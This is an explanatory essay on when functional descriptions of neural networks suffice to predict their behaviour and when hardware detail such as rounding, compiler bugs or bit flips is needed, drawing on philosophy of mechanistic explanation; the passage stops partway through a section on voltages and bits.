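# Functional and physical explanations of neural networks: when hardware detail is needed to predict behaviour

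## Four ways to describe the same neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the function gives useful outputs. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers can write down such a function and study it without mentioning a machine, and most work on how networks behave does this. But language models run on chips, which round numbers off, run buggy code, wear out and occasionally multiply incorrectly. A functional sketch describes what a network computes but leaves out how it is physically implemented. Philosophers of science have a related term, the mechanism sketch, and they disagree about whether such a sketch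 is enough for an explanation.

### One prediction, from weights to voltages

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model continues with "Paris". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines as words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. A layer mostly computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Part of each layer also mixes information between tokens, which is how "France" influences the computation at the end of the sentence. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each prompt, while the weights in the sums stay the same.

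After the last layer, one more multiplication gives a score, called a logit, to every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the network gives "Paris" a logit of 18.0, "located" 15.5, and every other token a much lower one. "Paris" is then about twelve times as probable as "located". The gap between the two highest logits, here 2.5, is called the logit margin. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, it prints "Paris", and a disturbance in the arithmetic would have to shift the two logits by more than 2.5 relative to each other to change that. If the software instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, as chat products often do, even a small disturbance changes the odds slightly. Either way, the software adds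 the new token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

Training adds a backward pass. The software compares the prediction with the actual next token in the training text and computes the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It processes examples in batches because the chips work much faster on many examples at once. Companies that serve a finished model batch requests from different users for the same reason.

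The chips are accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which have many arithmetic circuits that work in parallel. An accelerator runs the network as a long series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. (In image recognition, "kernel" has an unrelated meaning, a filter that slides across a picture.) A typical kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, copies the tiles from memory to the arithmetic circuits, multiplies them, adds up the partial sums and writes the result back to memory. At the lowest level, each bit is an amount of charge in a memory cell or a voltage on a wire, and the circuits treat it as a 1 above some threshold and a 0 below it.

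Groups of bits encode floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for its TPUs and that many other AI chips now support, one bit holds the sign $s$, eight bits hold the exponent $e$ and seven hold the fraction $f$. Apart from a few reserved patterns, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right)$$

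The pattern 0 10000000 1001001 has $s=0$, $e=128$ and $f=73$, which represents 3.140625, the closest bfloat16 number to π. The next number up is 3.15625. The exact square of 3.140625 is 9.863525390625, which bfloat16 cannot represent, so a chip that must store the result in bfloat16 stores 9.875.

### The four descriptions

A simplified account uses a few lines of human-readable text, rather than billions of weights, to describe the algorithm that a trained network has learned. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) offers a candidate account of factual recall, still open to testing, that fits the Paris example. In this account, the network raises the scores of attributes associated with the subject (France), does the same for the relation (capital) and for subject and relation together, adds up the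 results, and outputs the attribute with the highest total.

The exact function is the architecture and all the weights, evaluated in ideal real-number arithmetic. For any prompt, it defines each logit to infinitely many decimal places. It is a mathematical object, and no computer has ever evaluated it exactly for a large model.

The specified program is the exact function plus the number format, the order of operations and the code, down to the machine instructions, that are meant to compute it. One exact function can have many specified programs. For example, a company might run the same weights in bfloat16 on one type of accelerator and in an 8-bit format on another, with different kernels for each.

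The physical run is what particular chips did at a particular time and place.

The simplified account, the exact function and the specified program are all functional sketches, because none of them includes the physical events. They differ greatly in how much detail they leave out.

### Three gaps

A simplified account can disagree with the exact function because it omits something the weights do. If the recall algorithm predicts "Paris" but the network's own arithmetic gives "a" a higher score (as in "a city on the Seine"), the account needs revising, and better chips or more decimal places will not help. Asking whether a functional description suffices here means asking how much of the function a person can leave out and still predict the output.

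The exact function can disagree with the specified program even when every component works as designed. The stored 9.875 is a small example. Rounding differences of that size build up over a long computation, and their combined effect depends on the order of the additions. Mistakes in the code can also cause a disagreement, including mistakes a compiler makes when it translates source code into machine instructions, because the chip then correctly executes the wrong instructions. The weights are known at this point, and the remaining question is whether they are enough to predict the network's behaviour or whether a prediction also requires the number format and the kernels.

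Events that the code doesn't specify can affect a physical run of a program. A particle can strike a memory cell, or a circuit with a manufacturing flaw can return the wrong result for a multiplication. Timing can also matter, because if the program doesn't fix the order of some additions, the order depends on when each parallel process finishes. In these cases, even a complete description of the software may not be enough to predict the result, because the missing information is about the particular chip and its state during the run.

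So a claim that the functional description suffices, or that it doesn't, is hard to assess until its author names the gap. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a paper on the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, calls neural networks deterministic functions and describes experiments on them as "perfectly reproducible". This is true of the exact function by definition. It is true of a specified program if the program fixes any random draws and the order of every operation that affects rounding. For physical runs, it is an empirical claim that engineers can check by repeating runs and counting the mismatches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to explain how networks generalise to new data. Treating physical runs as perfectly reproducible may well be harmless for that purpose, but calling the network a function does not establish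 that it is.

"Functional" is a relative term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a hierarchy of levels, from a user's intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to physical execution. It reports Raymond Turner's view that each level defines the function of the level below it and provides the structure for the level above. A network's weights fit this pattern because they are both the structure that realises the recall algorithm and the function that the kernels have to realise. The same entry gives William Duncan's distinction between a bug, where a program departs from its specification, and a malfunction, where a machine departs from its program. It also reports James Fetzer's 1988 argument that a mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but that only observation can show whether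 a physical machine executes the program correctly.

### Fault, error, failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, and the standard source for these terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or suspected cause of an error.

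In the Paris example, a cosmic ray could disturb a memory cell (the fault) and leave one stored weight with the wrong value (the error). That weight would produce wrong activations, which would spread through the later layers and shift the logits. If the logit for "Lyon" then exceeds the one for "Paris", the user sees a wrong answer (the failure).

The chain can break at any link. A defective circuit may sit idle, or receive only inputs that it handles correctly, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant until some input activates it. Many errors also vanish before they reach the output. The system may hold a spare copy of the damaged value, may overwrite it, or may never need it. Neural networks add escapes of their own. If an error turns an activation of −3 into −7 and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, nothing remains of it. The disappearance of an error before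 it reaches the output is called masking. (Avižienis and colleagues keep that word for deliberate protection, whereas work on neural networks commonly applies it to lucky escapes as well.)

They also call a fault solid if the same conditions reliably activate it again, and elusive if they do not, which makes it much harder to trace. A second distinction is whether a failure comes with a warning signal. When hardware returns a wrong result without a warning, the failure is called silent data corruption.

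Whether a result counts as an error depends on the standard used. The stored 9.875 is an error relative to the exact function but correct relative to the specified program, and a chip that produced any other value would be suspect. The specified program is the natural standard for hardware faults because it defines what a working chip should do. By a user's standard, the answer will be wrong if training has left the network with weights that favour "Lyon", even if every circuit works perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this distinction to Alan Turing, who in 1950 separated errors of functioning, in which the machine does not carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it does but the result is still not what anyone wanted.

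### Marr's levels and Creel's three kinds of transparency

Many papers on language models borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that information-processing systems need analysis at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses. The implementation level concerns how those steps are carried out physically. One of Marr's examples, as Ku and colleagues retell it, is a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the items are entered in, and ordinary arithmetic guarantees this. Floating-point addition does not, so on a real computer that uses it, the order can change the total.

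Few dispute that the simplified account belongs at Marr's algorithmic level, but authors disagree about what belongs at the implementation level below it. Ku and colleagues put weights, artificial neurons and circuits (groups of neurons that work together) there. Vilas and colleagues do something similar and call the network a "virtual substrate", the counterpart of a brain's tissue. The philosopher Eleni Angelou puts chips there instead. Her online essay *three levels for large language model cognition* lists GPUs, TPUs and memory, and gives rounding and synchronisation errors as typical effects at this level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include both the multiplications by the weights and the hardware that performs them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, gives Python code running on a MacBook as an example, which puts program and machine in a single level.

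"Implementation" can therefore mean the exact function, the specified program or the physical run, and this ambiguity makes some claims about it misleading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that we know "essentially all there is to know formally" about the implementation level, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* also calls that level well understood. This is fair for the weights, which anyone with access can read from a file, but false for a processor that miscalculates only when it is hot, so the first claim depends mostly on the qualifier "formally". Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" for these systems, because where to draw the lines between levels is a choice that needs defending. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) proposes a fourth level, computational architecture (processors, memory and how they fit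 together), between the algorithm and the technology that implements it. This separates the design of a chip from the material it is made of, but still leaves no obvious place for one chip's behaviour on one occasion, because all of these levels describe kinds of system rather than individual events.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran in a particular instance, including the hardware and the input data. She argues that a person can have any of these without the others. For example, someone given a neural network's weights and an image could in principle trace every neuron's response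 and still not understand why the network classified the image as it did. That person would have some structural transparency but no functional transparency.

Creel's scheme matches the four descriptions closely but not exactly. A good simplified account gives functional transparency about what the network has learned. The exact function and the specified program both fall under structural transparency, so the scheme does not distinguish between them, though one of Creel's own examples shows how they can differ. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found both coding errors and differences in numerical accuracy. The physical run corresponds to run transparency, although Creel also includes the translation of a program into machine code, which is part of the specified program in this report's terms.

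Creel's hardware example is balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. At high altitude, cosmic rays flip bits in the telescopes' electronics and corrupt the data. The teams use special circuits that resist these flips and that detect and repair the ones that still happen. Creel writes that the errors would be "difficult to detect" for someone with access only to the algorithm or the code, and that pinpointing them takes knowledge of the hardware and of the data stored in that run. In fact, reading the algorithm or the code can never show that a ray struck, because both are the same whether or not one did. Running the program again and comparing the outputs might show it, but that relies on evidence from particular runs.

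A neural network running on an accelerator is in the same position as the telescope's software, but it does far more arithmetic. Which of its behaviours can we predict and explain from a functional sketch, and how detailed must the sketch be? When must the explanation also include rounding, compiler bugs, timing, flipped bits or defective chips?

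## Does an explanation need the physical details?

Philosophers of science have mostly debated this question about brains. A psychologist can describe how people recognise faces or remember lists without mentioning neurons, and philosophers disagree about whether such a description explains anything until it includes them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still treats the question as unsettled. The same dispute arises for neural networks, where the physical details are those of the chips.

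Both sides accept that an explanation must do more than predict. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. As Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, the storm would come even if someone had destroyed every barometer. The question is what else a description needs in order to explain, and whether it must include physical parts.

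### Mechanisms and functional analyses

The new mechanists are philosophers who hold that biologists and neuroscientists typically explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it. Their questions became a major focus of the philosophy of science around 2000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) summarises the definition that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave in 2000. A mechanism consists of entities, which are parts with a location, a structure and an orientation, and activities, which are what the parts do and have a rate and a duration. The organisation of the parts and activities determines how they jointly produce the phenomenon.

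The kidney keeps the concentration of blood plasma steady. Siegel and Craver explain this mechanistically by describing how the kidney's filters (the glomeruli) and a looped tube (the loop of Henle) work together. They call this a constitutive explanation because it explains what a whole does by what its parts do. An etiological explanation cites earlier causes, such as how the kidney evolved. A neural network's training data belong to an etiological explanation of its behaviour, and its internal circuits belong to a constitutive one.

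Mechanisms are also nested. A glomerulus, for example, has parts that have parts of their own. Rabiza notes that, in practice, an explanation stops at components that researchers in the field consider unproblematic.

Functional analysis explains a system's capacities without describing its parts. Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) began with a problem raised by the philosopher Carl Hempel, that statements about what the heartbeat is for seem to explain nothing. Cummins solved it by using functions to explain what a larger system can do, and he applied the method to psychology in a 1983 book. A functional analysis breaks a complex capacity down into simpler capacities of the same system and describes how the system combines them.

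*Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) describes Cummins's analysis of why an afterimage, the patch that lingers after a bright light, seems to shrink when a person walks towards the wall on which it appears. Cummins breaks this effect down into the abilities to tell whether an object is present, register the size of the image on the retina, determine the distance, and compute an apparent size from the retinal size and the distance. He required independent evidence that the person has each ability, but said that such an analysis seems to put "no constraints at all" on how the system divides into parts.

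The factual recall algorithm from the Paris example is a functional analysis in this sense, because it lists steps without specifying what carries them out. If researchers then find the neurons responsible for each step, they have a mechanism at the level of the network, but still only a sketch of one at the level of the chip.

### The mechanism-sketch argument

In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that functional analyses are unfinished mechanistic explanations. Craver had already defined a mechanism sketch as an incomplete model of a mechanism, one that describes some of the parts, activities or organisation and leaves gaps. Filler words such as "process" or "control" often mark the gaps. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, a later paper in the journal *Erkenntnis*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

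1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. Therefore, psychological explanations are mechanistic.

Nearly all the disagreement is about premise 2, which Piccinini and Craver defend separately for three kinds of functional analysis. The first, task analysis, divides a capacity into smaller ones. For example, following a recipe requires reading and recognising ingredients. They argue that a real sub-capacity, unlike an arbitrary slice of the whole, must belong to some component or arrangement of components. The second is "boxology", their name for box-and-arrow diagrams of components that psychologists define only by what they do. Many such diagrams fit the same behaviour, and they argue that asking which boxes correspond to real components leads to better diagrams.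 The third kind refers to internal states, which they argue must be states of some component.

All three defences rest on the problem that two models with different internal steps can predict exactly the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show which is right. Piccinini and Craver say that if a modeller makes no commitment about components, nothing separates an explanation from a model that happens to predict well.

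Two programs that give identical answers when working can fail differently when damaged. Suppose one program adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 column by column, carrying a digit when necessary, and another looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. If a single table entry is wrong, one sum is wrong. If the first program loses the carry from the units column, 4,500 sums are wrong, each by ten. To predict the effect of damage, a person needs to know the steps each program follows as well as its input-output behaviour. Those steps are part of the algorithm and can be described without mentioning silicon, so the example supports a demand for internal structure more clearly than a demand for physical structure.

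Piccinini and Craver want neuroscience to integrate with psychology, not replace it. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, notes that they leave psychologists free to choose their own phenomena, experiments and concepts, and allow different neural structures to realise the same functional component. Piccinini's blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* describes this integration as filling in the structural aspects missing from a functional analysis, which turns the analysis into a full mechanistic explanation.

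### Can a functional explanation be complete?

Weiskopf thinks that many psychological models are complete explanations without physical details. One of his examples is ALCOVE, a computer model of how people sort things into categories. It stores individual examples, compares a new object with them along dimensions such as size and colour, and picks the category whose examples are most similar. Attention "gates" give some dimensions more weight than others. Psychologists have tested ALCOVE against many sets of human data. They can also change its settings or damage it artificially to work out what would have happened under other conditions, so it meets a standard test of an explanation.

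Yet an attention gate may not correspond to any particular place in the brain. Researchers can refine the model, but Weiskopf expects the added details to be functional too, so refinement need not bring it closer to anatomy. Some models contain parts that their designers know to be impossible. JIM, a 1992 model of object recognition, has links that transmit signals infinitely fast, because the model needs certain cells to fire in step. The brain has some way of synchronising cells, but it has no infinitely fast links. Weiskopf adds that the term "sketch" conflates omitting detail, which is often harmless, with being false.

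Siegel and Craver reply to such critics by asking what the model is supposed to explain. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why Anna's balloon popped when she heated it with a hair dryer. It does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact mathematically. Similarly, a model that only summarises a system's inputs and outputs cannot explain how the system produces those outputs.

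However, Siegel and Craver ask for little more than this. They accept a model as a genuine constitutive explanation, though perhaps an unsatisfying one, if it captures how the real mechanism is organised, even when it leaves out specific neural parts. Weiskopf requires the brain to contain a stable pattern of organisation that carries out the model's processes. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "mechanism". The philosopher Stuart Glennan calls such models mechanistic and allows their parts to be spread across the brain. Weiskopf objects that if parts can be that diffuse, it is unclear what "mechanism" still means. This disagreement over the label matters little for predicting a network's output.

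*Mechanism or Bust?* (Shapiro, 2017) gives a more direct counterexample, which *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) examines in detail. In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of numbers, waited, and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They answered equally fast either way. If they had stopped searching at the first match, they would on average have answered sooner when the number was on the list. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before they answer. This explains the equal times, and it is hard to see what naming the brain regions involved would add.

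Rumana concedes the point and tries to save the mechanist argument by narrowing it. Sternberg wanted to know why the times were equal rather than shorter when there was a match, which is a contrastive question. Rumana agrees that a functional answer can be enough for contrastive questions. It can also be enough for questions about general types of behaviour, because a functional pattern can stay the same while the structures underneath vary. The narrower argument covers only the full explanation of a single event, which must include everything that made a difference to it. For example, an explanation of why Socrates died rather than lived needs the poison and little else, but a full account of his death needs everything that affected how it happened. Rumana thinks there is no reason for a full explanation to include functional factors and exclude structural ones.

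This is a large concession because most questions about networks, such as how a model recalls capitals or why it refuses some requests, are general or contrastive. But questions about hardware faults are often about single events, and Rumana's version of the argument applies to those.

Rumana adds her own objection, based on tasks. In Sternberg's experiment, ink marks stood for digits, digits stood for numbers, and the instructions made pulling one lever correct and the other incorrect. If a functional analysis explains how people give correct answers, it has to refer to what makes an answer correct, and on Rumana's view that is not part of anyone's brain. Functional analysis would then include something that mechanistic explanation leaves out. A mechanist can reply that a task is just what a mechanism does, or what natural selection shaped it to do. Rumana doubts that this captures correctness,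 but says her conclusion depends on how one thinks of tasks. The objection is fairly intuitive for neural networks. If a network is asked for the capital of France, "Paris" is the right answer because of a fact about France, and inspecting the weights or the chips would not establish that fact.

*The Distinctness Question* raises a different objection to the argument. Premise 2 is that psychologists intend the boxes they draw to refer to neural structures. Piccinini and Craver support it by arguing that functional analyses otherwise explain nothing, but that is a claim about what psychologists ought to do, not what they actually do. The paper suggests that a better test would be whether psychologists replace functional terms with neural ones over time. The philosopher Catherine Stinson has found several cases in research on attention and memory where they did not.

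A mechanist might respond that the argument is an inference to the best explanation: functional analyses succeed as explanations, and the best explanation of their success is that they describe mechanisms. The paper argues that this would cover only successful analyses, and that Piccinini and Craver's wording does not fit such a reading. This seems a fair criticism of the 2011 argument, but it matters less for neural networks, where people need to answer the normative question of what an explanation should include.

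### How much detail is enough?

If filling in gaps always improves a sketch, the best explanation of why a network printed "Paris" would describe every transistor. Critics see this as a serious problem for the mechanists, because scientists routinely leave out details without seeming to make their explanations worse. One reason, Barberis argues, is that a model that describes one system in great detail applies to fewer systems, so gaining precision means losing generality. If mechanists value generality, they have no grounds for calling a general functional analysis defective. If they don't, functional analysis has different goals from mechanistic explanation and is not a version of it. An explanation of a network in terms of its weights is more general than one in terms of a particular chip's transistors, because it holds on every machine that runs the weights properly.

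Craver denies that he ever thought more detail was always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he has pointed out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists leave things out for good practical reasons. This reply isn't enough by itself, because a detail omitted for convenience would still belong in the ideal explanation.

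In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan gave the stronger answer that only relevant details improve an explanation. Kohár and Krickel (2020) explain in *Compare and Contrast* that, on this view, what needs explaining is why one outcome occurs rather than another, and this contrast determines which details are relevant. An explanation is complete when it includes every detail that makes a difference to which of the two outcomes occurs. Even an ideal explanation can omit details that make no difference.

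Whether an explanation needs hardware detail depends on the difference it has to explain. Suppose someone asks why a model printed "Paris" rather than "Lyon". The weights make the difference, and with a comfortable logit margin, any working chip would have given the same answer, so the explanation doesn't need to mention the chip. Now suppose the model printed "Paris" on Monday and "Lyon" on Tuesday, with the same program, the same prompt and no random sampling. The specified weights and code were the same on both days, so they cannot explain why the outputs differed. The explanation has to mention something that changed between the two physical runs.

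Kohár and Krickel see two difficulties. The first is that mechanists have not made clear how to determine relevance when the thing to be explained is a contrast. The second is what they call the "Vertical More Details are Better" objection. Restricting an explanation to difference-makers removes irrelevant details, but it may not stop the explanation from needing ever lower levels of detail. If a weight makes a difference to whether the model answers "Paris" rather than "Lyon", so do the sixteen bits that store the weight, the charges that store the bits, and the electrons that make up the charges. A complete explanation would therefore seem to need all of them.

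Kohár and Krickel believe a modified mechanist account can meet both difficulties. Explanations usually stop at components that a field finds unproblematic, but this is only a partial answer because whether an explanation is complete then depends on who is asking. A programmer can treat a multiplication circuit as unproblematic, but an engineer investigating wrong products can't. A more principled reason to stop would be that the electrons make no further difference once the weight's value is fixed, a property known as conditional irrelevance.

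### Rabiza's case for sketches of deep networks

Rabiza applies these ideas to deep neural networks, which have many layers. He is concerned with explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the decisions of such systems understandable. He considers the objection that a network cannot be a mechanism because it is only a mathematical specification, which computers simulate by multiplying matrices. A complete mechanistic explanation would also have to describe the computer.

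Rabiza's first reply draws on Piccinini and Craver. A functional description limits the hardware, because a machine can only run the network if it has enough distinguishable states and can change them in the required ways. Within those limits, the machine could be mechanical, electronic or magnetic. A description of the network is therefore a mechanism sketch that deliberately omits some structure. He accepts that the sketch is not causally complete, meaning it leaves out some factors that make a difference to the behaviour.

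Piccinini's second reply is that the purpose of computing systems is to manipulate variables according to rules, and that researchers can identify a system's parts by what they contribute to that purpose. He applies this even to a Turing machine that nobody has built. Its tape and processing device have functions, and their organised activity explains what the machine computes.

Rabiza concludes that a sketch is enough for XAI research, where fine-grained physical information is "often unnecessary". He supports this with two case studies, neither of which required knowing anything about voltages. Researchers at OpenAI traced the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. They then used what they had learned to set the weights of a blank network by hand, and the resulting curve detectors closely resembled the originals. Researchers at Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons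 in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, patterns of activity that people found much easier to interpret than single neurons.

The two studies are good evidence that researchers can find out what a network has learned without studying its hardware. They provide no evidence about faulty hardware, because both compare one functional description with another on the assumption that the computers worked.

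In a footnote, Rabiza allows for exceptions where the physical medium affects performance, such as a large language model on a smartphone, or image recognition on inadequate hardware in a self-driving car. The obvious problem is speed, since a slow chip may compute exactly the right output but too late for the car to brake. A reader's comment under Piccinini's blog post adds that analysing an algorithm can show how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, but converting steps into seconds requires constants that depend on the machine. Knowing the exact function is not enough to predict a delay, because the function doesn't specify how long it takes to compute.

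### Testing the condition about miscomputation

Rabiza's main claim is that a network's abilities depend on its functional organisation rather than its physical makeup, provided that the hardware has the necessary states and "avoids miscomputation". Roughly, a system miscomputes when it produces a result other than the one it should have computed. Without a more precise definition of miscomputation, the claim is close to the tautology that a functional description predicts the output whenever the machine does what the description specifies.

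Philosophers disagree about how to make the idea precise. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify errors, of which malfunction is only one type, by the level of design or implementation at which they occur. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, neither of which is a special computational kind of malfunction. If Dewhurst is right, Rabiza's condition is two conditions, one on the chips and one on the code. These need separate checks because a chip that passes every hardware test can still run a mistranslated program.

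Whether Rabiza's condition holds also depends on the standard of correctness. It practically never holds if the standard is the exact function, because chips round numbers, but it holds for most runs if the standard is the specified program. In that case, a sufficient sketch has to be the program itself, including its number format and order of operations, which is far more detailed than the circuits and features in Rabiza's case studies. Those simpler descriptions can still predict the output if the rounding differences are too small to matter, but that is an additional assumption that needs to be checked.

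Even if the specified program is the standard for what counts as a miscomputation, a prediction can be correct when the hardware miscomputes, because masking can remove the error before it reaches the output. A prediction can also fail on faultless hardware if the program leaves the order of some additions open, since the order can change the rounded result.

A good defence of Rabiza's wording is that it concerns abilities. A model that correctly answers thousands of questions about capitals still has that ability if a particle strike spoils one answer. Rare errors hardly matter to a claim about what the model can do, so a sketch is enough. But XAI is also used to explain individual decisions. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an explanation based on the weights is true only if that run executed the program correctly, or if any errors disappeared before reaching the decision.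 The weights cannot show whether either condition held. Rabiza acknowledges that his approach does not provide Creel's run transparency, and that it typically misses the effects of compilation and of live interactions between software and hardware.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three "stances" from which a person can predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The intentional stance is to treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win, and so to expect a good move. The design stance is to work from the program and assume that every part works as designed. The physical stance is to work from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. Predicting a move from the physical stance would take far too much work, so people use one of the other two. But a design-stance prediction is reliable only as long as nothing malfunctions. If water gets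 into the computer's circuits, people can no longer use the program to predict what it will do and have to use the physical stance.

To switch stances, though, a person has to know that something has gone wrong, which is obvious when a computer is flooded. If a silent hardware error makes a network print "Lyon", an observer who sees only the output has no reason to suspect the chip, because a network that learned the wrong capital would print the same thing. Running the network again on a different machine may distinguish the two cases, because the wrong answer should recur only if the weights produce it.

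The physical stance is also sometimes needed only briefly. Suppose an engineer learns that a particle strike has flipped one bit of a stored weight. Physics explains why the bit flipped, but she can compute the new logits by changing that weight in the functional description. A chip that multiplies incorrectly only when hot is much harder to predict, because she would have to know which multiplications go wrong, at what temperature, and by how much.

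## A test for when lower-level detail can be ignored

Conditional irrelevance would give a principled reason to leave lower-level detail out of an explanation, but it has to be tested, because omitting detail does not show that the detail is irrelevant. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in the *Introduction* to *Levels of Explanation*, call merely descriptive levels "cheap" because any arbitrary choice of what to omit produces one. For example, dropping decimal places from a measurement would create a new level without explaining anything.

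### Conditional irrelevance

The philosopher Jim Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, builds a test out of interventions, which are changes that an experimenter (or nature) imposes on a variable from outside. On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X reliably changes Y. The test involves three groups of variables. E is the outcome to be explained. L is a large set of lower-level variables, such as the positions and momenta of all the molecules in a gas. U is a much smaller set of upper-level variables, such as the gas's temperature. The steps are:

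1. Check that L matters to E, meaning that some intervention on L changes E.
2. Check that U matters to E in the same sense.
3. Set U to some value u by an intervention and hold it there.
4. Change L by further interventions, using only values that are consistent with u.
5. If no such change alters E, whatever the value of u, then L is irrelevant to E conditional on U.

For a deterministic system, let $\ell$ be a complete lower-level state, $U(\ell)$ the upper-level value that this state produces, and $E(\ell)$ the outcome. The last step then requires, for every pair of lower-level states,

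$$U(\ell) = U(\ell') \;\Rightarrow\; E(\ell) = E(\ell')$$

In a gas, L has six numbers for each molecule, or more than $10^{24}$ in total. The molecules matter to the pressure, because speeding them all up raises it. But with the volume and temperature fixed, almost every arrangement of molecules gives the same pressure, and the exceptions practically never occur.

A complete explanation therefore doesn't have to keep descending to lower levels. If U already carries everything in L that makes a difference to E, an explanation that mentions only U leaves out nothing relevant to E. Woodward claims only that scientists may use the upper-level variables. He doesn't say that a lower-level explanation would be worse if someone managed to produce one. Explaining "Paris" by listing electrons, for example, would be tedious but still correct.

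Whether the condition holds depends on which outcome E we want to explain. Temperature and pressure are enough to explain much of what a gas does, but explaining its specific heat (the energy needed to warm it) requires quantum mechanics. The bits inside a chip may also be enough to explain which token a model printed, but not how much electricity the chip used to print it, which depends on the voltages.

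Woodward also treats autonomy, his word for how little an upper-level theory depends on lower-level information, as a matter of degree. His example in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, his comments for a 2023 workshop, is the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They need a few numbers from the molecular level, such as the fluid's viscosity, but the equations need no correction. A functional sketch of a network plus one measured error rate for the chip would have a similar degree of autonomy.

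Under a looser version of the condition, lower-level detail could also be ignored if it matters only for a few values of L, or only for values that are unlikely to occur in practice. The same applies if it accounts for little of the variation in E, or if it involves very fast changes that settle before they can affect anything.

### Robertson's partial autonomy

Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, restates the test in terms of probabilities. Let b be a lower-level fact, B the upper-level fact that b gives rise to, and A another upper-level fact that depends on B. For a kettle, b is the exact motion of the water molecules, B is a temperature of 100°C, and A is the water boiling. The motion matters, because

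$$P(A \mid b) > P(A)$$

but once the temperature is given, the motion adds little or nothing:

$$P(A \mid B \,\&\, b) \approx P(A \mid B)$$

Robertson uses "approximately equal" because of what she calls deviant microstates, which are lower-level states that produce B but then lead to something other than A. Her example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. One pattern, the glider, moves diagonally at a steady speed, so an observer can predict its position without tracking the individual cells. But if debris is drifting towards the glider, the two collide and the glider is destroyed, which the observer can predict only from the full grid.

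Scientists can often restore an exact rule by stating background conditions that exclude the deviant states. The rule about kettles, for example, holds only at normal air pressure, since water boils at a lower temperature on top of Everest. Rabiza's proviso that the hardware "avoids miscomputation" is another such condition.

Autonomy can also be partial because it applies to particular facts rather than whole theories. Evolutionary biology explains, without quantum physics, why European robins migrate, but Robertson writes that describing how they navigate requires quantum mechanics. So there may be no single answer to whether a language model's behaviour is independent of its hardware.

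### Voltages and bits

Robertson mentions in passing that the exact shape of a signal doesn't matter as long as it carries the right digital data. A circuit that adds two one-bit numbers illustrates this. The voltages in this example are made up, but the design principle is standard.

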